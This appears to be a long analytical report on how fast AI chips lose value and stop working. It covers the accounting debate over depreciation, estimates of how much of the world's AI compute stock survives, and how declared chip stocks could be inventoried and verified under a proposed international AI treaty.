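Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, set out his argument about AI chips on X in November 2025. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge* goes through it step by step. Nvidia releases new products every two to three years. Because each one makes the last much less valuable, Burry thinks a chip has an economic life of only two or three years. The cloud companies spread the cost over five or six years, so he argues that their reported profits are too high.

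Michael Burry put the missing depreciation at $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He estimated that this would inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says ‘You Could Have Heard It First’*. He also called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". The fraud accusation is weak, because accounting rules require companies to revise their estimates when they learn something new, and Amazon and Meta disclosed the effects of their revisions. In September 2026 Burry stressed that he was not alleging fraud.

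His arithmetic is sound if chips last only two or three years. Suppose the owner of the example fleet bought another $300 million fleet every year. In the third year, the owner would record $300 million in depreciation with a three-year life, but only $150 million with a six-year life. By the sixth year, the charge would be $300 million either way, because an owner using a six-year life would then be depreciating six fleets at $50 million each. Assuming too long a life inflates profit mainly while a fleet is young and growing, as AI fleets are now.

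If three years were the correct life, the $176 billion estimate would probably be too low today. The original cost of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software rose 63% in the year to June 2026. Depreciating these assets over three years instead of six would add about $36 billion a year to Microsoft's charge, or $108 billion over three years, even if it bought nothing more. The dispute is therefore about how quickly old chips lose their usefulness.

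Burry profits if investors come to agree with him. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble* reports that by the autumn of 2026 he held put options on Nvidia, which gain value when its shares fall. He had also bet against Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius.

### The Princeton posts

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, had argued for an even shorter life a month before Burry. His *Lifespan of AI Chips* put it at one to three years. He has no obvious financial stake, and his main concern is competition. He argues that long accounting lives make AI look cheaper than it is, which helps the largest companies price aggressively and lock in customers before the real costs appear.

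Kshirsagar's example is Microsoft's spending of about $80 billion a year, half of it on computing hardware. Depreciating that half over three years creates an expense of about $13 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion over six years. Kshirsagar calls the difference a cushion that lets Microsoft subsidise its partner OpenAI. But depreciation isn't a payment, and Microsoft has spent the same $40 billion under either schedule, so the longer one leaves it with no extra cash for price cuts. The longer schedule could still help indirectly, as Kshirsagar also says, if higher reported profits persuade investors to supply money on better terms.

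Kshirsagar's evidence for the short life is thin. He cites an anonymous claim, which he attributes to a Google architect, that GPUs last one to three years. That doesn't fit the failure records from Meta's clusters or Google's continued use of old TPUs. He also points out that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as an H100. That is a good reason for an H100 to rent for less, but it can still earn far more than it costs to run. Barclays cut its earnings forecasts to allow for faster depreciation, but the cut reflects its analysts' assumptions and isn't evidence of how long the chips last.

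Kshirsagar's second post, for Princeton CITP in December 2025, is stronger. It responds to the claim that resale buyers justify long accounting lives. He argues that they do so only if there are enough buyers for the old chips, new chips don't arrive faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and rental prices show the demand. He compares the market to Tesla's, where price cuts on new cars made used ones lose 25–30% of their value a year. He also notes that buyers of used H100s need power, cooling and expertise, so they would mostly be the same companies that would be selling them.

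But he was wrong about rents. In mid-December 2025, H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, which he described as operating costs plus a small margin. An H100 cost about $0.30 an hour to run, so its rent was seven times its running cost. He also expected H100s in power-constrained data centres to become uneconomic at any rent once Blackwell chips were widely available, but H100 rents rose in 2026 as Blackwell chips spread.

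His doubt about the number of buyers applies more to the chips being sold now. He cited Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue of more than $115 billion. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that this revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 alone. Around 2030, owners will have to find uses for far more four-year-old chips than they do today.

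### What the chip's makers and owners replied

Nvidia first replied in November 2025 that its customers assume chips last four to six years, based on how long and how heavily they see them run. This adds little, because Nvidia sells the chips. Burry was disputing those same estimates, so repeating them doesn't answer him unless Nvidia also shows the usage data.

The research firm Alpine Macro answered Burry's claim about value more directly. Ma reports that the firm cited better software, demand for inference, and demand from China, where it expects buyers to keep getting American chips through the black market if they can't get them legally. An American cloud company can't plan to sell its chips illegally, so it shouldn't count black-market demand in its estimate of residual value. That demand may still raise prices on the legal market by reducing the supply of used chips there.

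Cloud companies' records are better evidence for a longer useful life. Zeoli notes that Google and Microsoft both withdrew the K80, an Nvidia GPU from 2014, after about seven years, and that Google Cloud retired its last P100s in September 2026, about ten years after that design's launch. He says the chips still worked in each case. These periods are measured from the launch of each design, so an individual chip may have served for less time, but they are hard to reconcile with a normal economic life of two or three years.

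In October 2026 several executives went further. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast on 12 October that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier. He also expected Meta to keep using GPUs after it had fully depreciated them, which would mean that the 5.5-year life in its accounts is too short. Rental prices support his claim that the H100's value had risen since 2025. But he gave the continuing shortage of computing power as the reason, and Meta's longer accounting life had recently added $2.59 billion to its profit.

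Jensen Huang gave his estimate of eight years or more in Berlin on 21 October. IT之家's *英伟达黄仁勋：GPU 寿命可达 8 年以上* reports his two reasons. Nvidia keeps improving the software for chips it has already sold, and so many companies can use them that an owner who loses one customer can find another. However, Nvidia does eventually end software support, as it did for the V100 eight years after launch.

Nvidia gains from a longer assumed life because it makes the chips look cheaper per year and easier to finance. 天极网 reports that in August Nvidia signed an agreement with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for computing power. Huang confirmed that Nvidia guarantees the resale value of chips in some deals, which lowers borrowing costs for neoclouds. These guarantees are better evidence of what Nvidia believes than a speech is, because Nvidia loses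 money on them if resale prices collapse. Their strength as evidence depends on how much of the value Nvidia covers and for how many years.

Elon Musk said on SpaceX's third-quarter results call that computing power per watt gains value over time because better AI models get more useful work out of it, and that H100s now rent for more than when they were new. The market data don't support his claim about rents for H100s in general. October's rent of $2.74 an hour is near the bottom of the range for one-year contracts in the second half of 2023. SpaceX rents out computing power on short contracts, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPU per l’AI, Huang e Musk*, so it gains directly when customers expect rents to keep rising.

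Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a milder version of the software argument in November, saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft has the same interest in long chip lives as Meta. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, replies that a company can spread the cost of its chips over too many years even if the chips still work. He adds that even with the right schedule, the chips may earn less than the same money could have earned elsewhere.

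Burry's answer to the 2026 figures starts with a chart that Nvidia showed investors in late September. It put the value of AI chips well above a five-year accelerated depreciation curve. Burry says the chart, which used data from Silicon Data, shows discounted future rents over an assumed physical life of eight years, not resale prices. If he is right, the chart can't prove that chips last eight years, because the calculation assumes they do. Silicon Data's figure of 158% for the B200 may come from the same model, which would help explain why the company's values are higher than the prices second-hand buyers pay.

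### Can a shortage prove a long life?

Burry also says that old chips rent for high prices only because memory and power are scarce, and that their rents will drop once the shortages ease and Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. He compares the neoclouds to the computer-leasing companies of the late 1960s, which spread the cost of their IBM machines over eight years, while IBM used four. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM brought out its System/370. By 1970 the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80%.

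The comparison is a good warning about debt, because a neocloud that borrows against its chips still has to repay the loan if rents fall. It is less useful for predicting when rents will fall. Blackwell was supposed to do to the H100 what the System/370 did to older IBM machines, but it hasn't so far, and Rubin is the next test.

Income from old chips still counts when it depends on a shortage, because accounting life covers the years a company expects to use its equipment, whatever makes the equipment worth using. With Burry's upper figure of three years, the example fleet would have had no book value after 2025, yet at October's rent it can still earn about $180 million a year. Three years was therefore too short for H100s bought in early 2023, and for the many A100s that are older and still rented.

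Burry was roughly right about the pace of new products, but he wrongly inferred that old chips would soon be worth little. The inference looked reasonable at the time because H100 contract prices had fallen for two years. They recovered only in 2026.

Six years will probably turn out to be about right for the 2023 chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in August that supply should remain tight until at least January 2028, when Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year ends. If Kress is right, the shortage will cover all but the last eleven months of the example fleet's six years. Nvidia has an interest in that forecast, since customers order early when they expect a shortage. Duprey (2026) quotes the forecast in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* but argues that high rents don't settle the accounting question.

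For chips bought at the end of 2026, a six-year life runs until the end of 2032, and Kress's forecast covers only the first thirteen months. The high rents of 2026 are very weak evidence about the other five years. Part of Burry's $176 billion could therefore still prove correct, because much of the depreciation in 2027 and 2028 will be on chips that companies bought in 2025 or later. But Burry's total assumes a two- to three-year life for the whole fleet, and the older chips have already lasted longer than that.

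Another of Burry's criticisms, which doesn't depend on rents, concerns equipment that isn't ready for use, on which companies don't yet charge depreciation. In September he counted more than $400 billion of unfinished assets at five hyperscalers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities*. He warned that Nvidia chips might be losing value in warehouses while the accounts showed no cost. Much of that sum is presumably buildings and power equipment, but depreciation will begin once the assets are ready, whatever useful life the companies assume for their chips.

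Even if a chip does last six years, spreading its cost evenly over that time can make profits look too good at first. Suppose a new chip's rent falls by 30% a year and customers always rent it. The owner collects 58% of the six-year rent in the first two years but records only 33% of the chip's cost as an expense. In the last two years, it collects 14% of the rent and records another 33% of the cost. Companies that bought most of their chips recently are still in the early years, when profits look too good.

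## How much computing power survives as chips age

Book values don't show how many chips still run, so anyone counting the world's computing power has to estimate how many chips makers have delivered and how many of them are still in service.

### Three sizes for one fleet

The gross stock is all the computing power that chipmakers have ever delivered. The surviving stock is the part still in service or able to run, and the stock by value is what the surviving chips would sell for.

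Economists who measure a country's machines and buildings use terms similar to those in this report, but with different meanings. In the OECD's manual *Measuring Capital*, the gross capital stock values assets still in use at the price of new ones. Because it excludes retired assets, it corresponds to the surviving stock here. The net capital stock values the same assets at what they are worth at their present age. The productive capital stock weights each asset by the work it can still do.

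| Stock | Closest OECD term | Example fleet at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross stock | None (total past deliveries) | 10,000 H100e |
| Surviving stock | Gross or productive capital stock | About 8,500 H100e |
| Stock by value | Net capital stock | About $157 million at March's resale price |

Most machines lose productive capacity before they fail. An old lorry, for example, spends more of its time in the garage. A chip is more like a light bulb and keeps roughly its full computing power until it fails. If an owner buys no chips for a year, the fleet may lose a quarter of its value but only 4% of its computing power.

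### Adding deliveries, subtracting retirements

Statistical offices rarely count machines directly. They use the perpetual-inventory method, which works like a warehouse ledger:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + deliveries − retirements

With an estimate of how many chips survive to each age, the whole stock can be built up from past deliveries:

surviving stock = sum over past years of (deliveries in that year × share of chips of that age still in service)

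The method suits chips because there is good evidence about sales and hardly any about scrapping. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter, but no company reports how many A100s its customers have scrapped. Retirement here means any permanent exit from service, whether the chip broke or its owner replaced it with a better one.

To estimate Nvidia's deliveries, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue the company reports for AI computing products, splits it between chip types using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by an average price. In the year to January 2025, that revenue was $102.3 billion. If about 80% came from H100s and H200s at an average of $28,200, Nvidia sold 2.9 million of them. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024 give a lower total of 2.7 million, probably because it sets the split separately for each quarter and Blackwell chips already had a large share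 by the end of the year.

Counting Google's TPUs takes more steps, because Google has mostly kept them for its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom, which handles their production, and divides that by a price per chip worked out from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's margin. For Amazon's Trainium, it relies mainly on one disclosure of volumes and the known size of some data centres. For Huawei's chips, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

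### From 15 million to about 31 million

Epoch AI's first total, in January 2026, was 15 million H100e and used Nvidia results only up to October 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. That figure very likely comes from a later version of Epoch AI's database, because both sources give the same growth since 2022, 3.3 times a year. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million.

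The database has been updated since, most recently on 24 November. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total peak computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. That year ended in the second quarter of 2026, according to ixbt's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Makers had sold about 12 million H100e by the middle of 2025, so the total by the middle of 2026 was about 31 million.

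A second calculation gives the same answer. Sales were about 4 million H100e in each of the last two quarters of 2025. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would mean about 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.3 million in the second. Adding those to 20 million gives about 31 million. The two calculations share most of their data, though, so an error in the sales estimates would affect both.

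All these totals are gross stocks, meaning they don't subtract retired chips. Epoch AI says it doesn't explicitly account for retirements because chips generally last several years and fast growth means retirements probably have little effect on the total. It assumes a typical life of three to six years.

The perpetual-inventory method can test this. The table starts from each year's deliveries, in millions of H100e. The figures for 2022 and 2023 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and the other two follow from its finding that the stock tripled in 2025. The calculation assumes all chips arrive in the middle of the year and uses the exponential survival curve from the discussion of failures. A rate of 0.04 a year is in the middle of the estimated range for permanent failures, 0.1 allows for owners switching off some working chips, and 0.3 is the rate in the GATE model.

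| Year of delivery | Delivered | Left at end of 2025, rate 0.04 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| Total | 20.0 | 19.3 | 18.3 | 15.4 |

At a rate of 0.04, leaving out retirements overstates the stock by less than a million H100e, which is well within the uncertainty of the sales estimates. At a rate of 0.3, retirements remove 4.6 million H100e, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together at the time (fewer than 4 million, by Epoch AI's best guess). Epoch AI's argument therefore holds only if the retirement rate is nearer 0.1 than 0.3. The evidence on failures and on old chips still in service suggests that it is.

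An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia chips up to the end of 2024, does seem to subtract retirements. Its total for the Volta generation falls by about a quarter between 2022 and late 2023, and its total for Ampere falls by about 8% during 2024. These totals couldn't fall if they only added up sales. The two drops together equal about 2.5% of the series' total Nvidia computing power at the end of 2024. The real deduction may be larger, because new A100s could have hidden the loss of old ones, but it doesn't look as large as 20%.

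The newer count also leaves out old chips, since it starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. This has the opposite effect but is too small to offset much. The Volta and Ampere chips in the older series totaled roughly 0.3 million H100e at the end of 2021, if the series uses 16-bit speeds.

### Why growth hides retirements

Suppose deliveries grow at a steady continuous rate g. Deliveries from a given number of years ago were then exp(−g × years) times today's, and adding up all of them gives today's yearly deliveries divided by g. If chips retire at a constant rate d, only exp(−d × years) of each past delivery is left. Adding up the survivors gives today's yearly deliveries divided by g + d. Dividing the survivors by the total gives:

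surviving share of the gross stock = g ÷ (g + d)

The continuous rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 3.3 times a year means g = 1.19. With d = 0.1, the surviving share is 1.19 ÷ 1.29, or 92%. With d = 0.3, it is 80%.

If every chip instead works for a fixed number of years and then retires, the formula is:

surviving share = 1 − 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(life in years)

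If every chip lasts three years and growth is 3.3 times a year, 97% of the computing power ever delivered survives. A constant retirement rate of 0.3 a year removes far more of the stock, even though it implies a slightly longer average life of 3.3 years. It removes more because it retires some chips in their first months, and in a boom most chips are new. With growth of 3.3 times a year, the average age of all the computing power ever delivered is only ten months.

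The table also covers slower growth in deliveries and a complete stop. The last column assumes that deliveries grew 3.3-fold a year and then stopped, and shows how much of the stock in service at that point is left five years later.

| How chips retire | Growth of 3.3 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 1.3 times a year | Five years after deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 0.04 | 97% | 96% | 87% | 82% |
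| Constant rate of 0.1 | 92% | 90% | 72% | 61% |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 80% | 75% | 47% | 22% |
| All after exactly 3 years | 97% | 94% | 54% | 0% |
| All after exactly 6 years | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 79% | 70% |

The second column, which assumes growth of 2.5 times a year, fits the present better than the first, because the first column's 3.3 is an average that includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. At 2.5 times a year, between 23 and 30 million of the 31 million H100e from the middle of 2026 would still be in service, depending on the constant rate.

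Old chips matter even less to some kinds of work. Li's index of agentic inference estimates how many long requests a chip can serve at once, for a model that already has 262,000 tokens in memory and has to process about 1,000 new ones. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the world's capacity for this work, compared with 50% of its peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Google's TPUv7 supplied 14%, and all other chips, including H100s and A100s, supplied the remaining 13%. These shares are based on predicted performance. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300, which is a Blackwell chip, reached only about half its predicted speed. If older chips come closer to their predicted speeds, their true share is larger.

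### Chips that aren't running yet

In a boom, a count of chips sold includes more new chips that aren't running yet than old chips that have stopped running. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are ready for installation, but operators still have to install them and connect the power. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server maker buys the chip, before it reaches a data centre.

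Ignoring retirements, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after the recorded sale, and 12 million if they start two quarters after. The extra quarter of delay lowers the estimate by 4 million H100e, almost as much as a retirement rate of 0.3 would.

A one-quarter lag and retirement rates of 0.04 to 0.1 give about 15 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. By mid-2026, about 25 million would have been installed, with 22 to 24 million still running. Using the gross figure of 31 million to estimate how much AI the world could run that summer would give a result about a third too high, mostly because it includes chips not yet installed.

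The installation lag stops mattering once deliveries stop, because the last chips are installed within months. Retirements then begin to matter a great deal.

### When deliveries slow or stop

Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, an industry that spent the same amount every year would still add roughly 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Epoch AI also warns that spending may not keep growing quickly after 2026, because it is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

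With d = 0.3, less than half of the gross stock survives at that growth rate. But the formula applies to a stock that has grown steadily for a long time, and after a slowdown the share takes years to fall that far. If growth dropped suddenly from 3.3 to 1.3 times a year, the surviving share would start at 80%, reach 57% after five years and fall below half only after about nine. Epoch AI could keep ignoring retirements for a year or two after a slowdown without much harm.

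There was little sign of a drop in chip purchases in late 2026. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s that quarter, while all the chipmakers in Epoch AI's data together delivered the equivalent of 1.3 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI sees some hints that growth in additions is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

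A war over Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all the leading chips, or an international agreement to end production could stop deliveries completely. If deliveries had stopped in the middle of 2026, a gross count would still be 31 million H100e in 2031. The surviving stock would be about 24 million at a rate of 0.04, 17 million at 0.1 and 5 million at 0.3. The highest and lowest of these estimates, which differ by less than a third before the stop, would differ almost fivefold five years later.

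Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to be sold in China under American export rules, but the rules were changed in October 2023 to ban both. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put total deliveries of the two chips at about 155,000 H100e. At the end of 2026, those chips are about three and a half years old on average. Some 134,000 H100e would be left at an annual loss rate of 0.04, 109,000 at 0.1 and 54,000 at 0.3. Worldwide growth of 2.5 times a year doesn't narrow this range, because no new A800s or H800s are being added. Estimates for any single owner or country that has stopped buying chips are uncertain for the same reason.

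The formulas treat d as fixed, but owners who can't buy newer chips have little reason to switch off working ones, so retirements would fall towards the rate of permanent failures. GATE's d of 0.3 is therefore least believable when newer chips are unavailable, which is also when it would matter most.

A long stop could still raise losses over time, because spares would run short and parts might wear out, as happened on Titan. A rate near 0.04 seems the best guess for the first few years. Nobody has good data on how a fleet of H100s or B200s would behave after five or six years, so any constant rate beyond that is a guess.

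### The AI 2027 forecast and the count so far

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the world's computing power from the supply side. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean expected the area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65 times a year, limited mainly by advanced packaging and fast memory, and the speed of each unit of area to grow 1.35 times a year. Together, these give growth of about 2.25 times a year.

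The table compares his figures with Epoch AI's, in millions of H100e. The "stock plus deliveries" column adds each year's forecast deliveries to his stock figure for the previous year.

| Year | Dean's deliveries | Dean's stock at year end | Stock plus deliveries | Chips sold, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | 19.5 | 20 |
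| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 43 | 42 to 48 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | 100 | |

The 2026 entry in the last column is an extrapolation. The low end assumes makers sold as much in the second half of the year as in the first, and the high end assumes sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year.

From 2024 to 2026, Dean's figure for the stock is slightly smaller than the previous year's stock plus new deliveries. If the difference represents retirements, they amount to 12% to 18% of the previous year's stock, which would be a reasonable allowance. But the 2027 figure equals the sum exactly, which implies no retirements that year, so rounding is at least as good an explanation. The forecast changes little either way, since the 2027 total would be 105 million without any losses instead of 100 million.

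The forecast was too high for the early years and has been too low since. For 2023, Dean's estimate for Nvidia was 1.2 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million. Dean added another 0.8 million for other makers, mainly Google, while Epoch AI's data include only about 0.2 million H100e of TPUs. Epoch AI also doesn't count chips from before 2022, which explains part of the remaining gap in the totals.

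By the end of 2025, sales had overtaken the forecast, and the total will almost certainly exceed Dean's 40 million by the end of 2026. If deliveries grow another 2.5 times in 2027, the total will reach 97 to 118 million. In April 2025, many readers thought a scenario that included 100 million by the end of 2027 was extreme, but that figure is now close to a continuation of the trend.

The two sources also define AI chips differently. Dean counts only chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's. Taken literally, that excludes the V100, which has about an eighth of an H100's performance, and Google's TPU v5e, which has about a fifth. The v5e made up about 12% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data for 2023. For that year, which chips are included affects the total more than any plausible number of retirements.

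### Chips in national accounts

Governments also record AI hardware, but they measure it in money. When an American company buys a server, the national accounts record the price as investment in information-processing equipment. If the server came from abroad, they also subtract it as an import. In the simplest case, all $300 million of the example fleet's chips are imported, so investment and imports each rise by $300 million and gross domestic product (GDP) doesn't change.

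*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) applies this to the boom of 2025. Spending on computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters. This growth added a lot to demand but much less to GDP, because factories abroad make most of the chips and assemble many of the servers.

The larger effect on GDP comes later, when companies rent out the chips or sell services that run on them. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that services from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them has. The estimate assumes the data centres stay as busy as they are now and keep charging similar prices.

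None of this can be used to count chips, because the accounts have no separate line for AI and put an H100 in the same category as an office computer. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis also uses the perpetual-inventory method to estimate the capital stock, but it subtracts lost value, typically a constant share each year, which produces a net stock in dollars. If prices of old chips fell quickly, this stock could shrink while the number of working chips and their total computing power kept rising.

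GDP is also measured before depreciation, so a chip that replaces a dead one counts as much as a chip that adds to the stock. When deliveries grow steadily, the share of new computing power that only replaces retired chips is d ÷ (g + d). At d = 0.3, that share is about 25% with today's growth of 2.5 times a year. It would eventually be 53% if growth slowed to 1.3 times a year, and would approach 100% if deliveries stopped growing. Carpinelli and colleagues list the short time before AI hardware needs replacing among the risks to the economy over the next several years. At d = 0.04, the share would be only 13% at the slower growth rate, so the size of that risk depends on the same uncertain retirement rate as the count of surviving chips.

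## Declared chip stocks and how they could be checked

The declared stock is what an owner or state reports, and the verified stock is the part that somebody else has checked. A global count can leave out dead chips during a boom because most of the stock is new. But an inspector checking one state's chips has to account for dead ones, because a chip missing from a data hall may have died, moved or changed hands.

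*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that depends on checks of declared chip stocks. The United States and China would lead a group of states in halting work towards AI that greatly outperforms humans. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and inspectors would police the ban mainly by tracking chips.

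### What a declaration would contain

A useful declaration would have an entry for every chip, with five pieces of information.

| Field | Entry for one chip in the example fleet | What an inspector can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number | The number on the chip and in the maker's sales records |
| Type | H100, 80 gigabytes | The maker's specifications |
| Place | Building, rack and server | Where the chip is on the day of a visit |
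| Owner | The company, and anyone renting the chip | Invoices and rental contracts |
| Status | Working, failed, in storage, sold or destroyed | A test of the chip, a receipt or a certificate |

The draft treaty would require much of this. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its chips that lists their location, type, quantity, available serial numbers and connections to each other. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. The requirement would cover any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

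Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a chip-by-chip list helpful but not strictly necessary, since a state could declare totals for each data centre. A list is much more useful than a total when the inspectors' count doesn't match the declaration. If they find 9,000 chips where the state declared 10,000, a total shows only that 1,000 are missing, while a list also lets them work out which ones and look for those serial numbers in repair records and other buildings.

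States may not want rivals to know where their chips are. Baker and colleagues think declarations of chip ownership are less sensitive than declarations of chip use, which would cover an AI company's models and data. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A printed serial number is weak proof of a chip's identity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that each chip could prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. The H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart don't know how well it would withstand an attack by a capable state.

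### The inventory balance

To compare the records with a count, an inspector calculates the inventory gap:

inventory gap = opening stock + arrivals − recorded removals − chips counted

The opening stock is the number of chips found in the last verified count. Arrivals include purchased chips and chips returned from repair. Recorded removals are chips whose departure is documented, for example by a buyer's receipt or a certificate of destruction. The count includes dead chips that are still on site.

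Suppose inspectors verify 8,500 chips in the example fleet at the end of 2026 and return a year later. In the meantime, the owner has bought 200 replacements, sold 1,000 chips and sent 150 failed ones for supervised destruction. The inspectors find 7,400 working chips and 110 failed ones in a storeroom, or 7,510 in total:

inventory gap = 8,500 + 200 − 1,150 − 7,510 = 40

A shortfall of 40 chips doesn't prove a violation, because a clerk may have entered a delivery twice, or five servers with eight chips each may be in another hall. The inspectors can ask about the 40 missing serial numbers. If they had counted 40 chips more than declared, they would have to ask where the extra chips came from. They should match serial numbers even when the totals agree, because a missing chip and an unrecorded one cancel out in the count.

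Inspectors don't have to read every serial number to have a good chance of finding a problem. They can pick entries at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a formula for testing newly made devices that also works for missing ones:

chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share inspected)^(number missing)

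In their example, testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a batch of 1,000 bad ones. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check for a 95% chance.

| Chips declared | Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | About 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | About 170,000 |

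A sample of 300 is enough to detect that 1% of a stock is missing, however large the stock is. But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, the size of the whole example fleet. If the treaty requires detecting a fixed number of missing chips, inspectors must check more chips as the stock grows.

Sampling from the owner's list can't reveal chips that the owner left off it. Baker and colleagues borrow a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A declaration must be correct (what it lists is true) and complete (it leaves nothing out). Random checks test whether the list is correct, but inspectors need outside information, such as chipmakers' sales records, to test whether it is complete.

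### Why dead chips have to stay in the count

Suppose a state has a million chips and receives no new ones. If between 3% and 9% fail in a year, between 910,000 and 970,000 will still work at the end of it. That range is 60,000 chips wide, six times the example fleet. An inspector who counted only working chips and accepted any total within the range could not tell whether 60,000 missing chips had failed or were running somewhere else.

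The range also widens with time. If the same share of the remaining chips fails every year, between 686,000 and 885,000 will still work after four years, a range of about 200,000.

Better failure data would narrow the range but not eliminate it. For a stock of a million chips, even the likeliest failure rates, 3 to 5% a year, leave a range of 20,000 chips after one year. This uncertainty is about the failure rate, and chance adds very little to it. If every chip independently had exactly a 4% chance of failing, the number of failures would rarely be more than 400 away from 40,000. The owner will usually know more than the inspector about the heat, workload and defects that affect the rate.

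The solution is to keep the dead chips, or to destroy them while inspectors watch. The assumed failure rate then drops out of the calculation:

| | 3% of chips fail | 9% of chips fail |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips counted | 970,000 | 910,000 |
| Failed chips, in storage or destroyed under supervision | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Total accounted for | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Inventory gap | 0 | 0 |

If 5,000 chips are missing, the gap is 5,000 in either column. A failure rate above the expected one would still be a useful warning sign. If an owner handed over 30% of its H100s as dead in one year, inspectors would have good reason to test some of them.

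The draft treaty takes this approach by counting broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until its technical body certifies their destruction. It also bars states from destroying chips without oversight. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, because somebody could otherwise repair and run them outside the monitored sites. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

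These rules would get in the way of ordinary repairs. The draft requires 14 days' notice and approval before any chip moves, and vendors repair many failed GPUs. At failure rates of 3 to 9% a year, a stock of a million chips would have 82 to 247 failures a day. If all of them had to go to the vendor, roughly 1,200 to 3,500 chips would be waiting for approval at any time. The draft also bans salvaging parts from dead chips without permission. This would hurt owners of old fleets most, since they may need salvaged parts once the manufacturer stops making new ones. A practical version would probably need standing approval for a few registered repair shops, with inspectors checking what goes in and out.

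### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have used a balance like this for decades. The European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines the term as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. This difference is rarely zero in a plant that handles plutonium as liquid, powder and scrap, because every measurement is slightly off. The plant's accountants therefore calculate how large a difference measurement error alone could produce, and anything larger needs another explanation.

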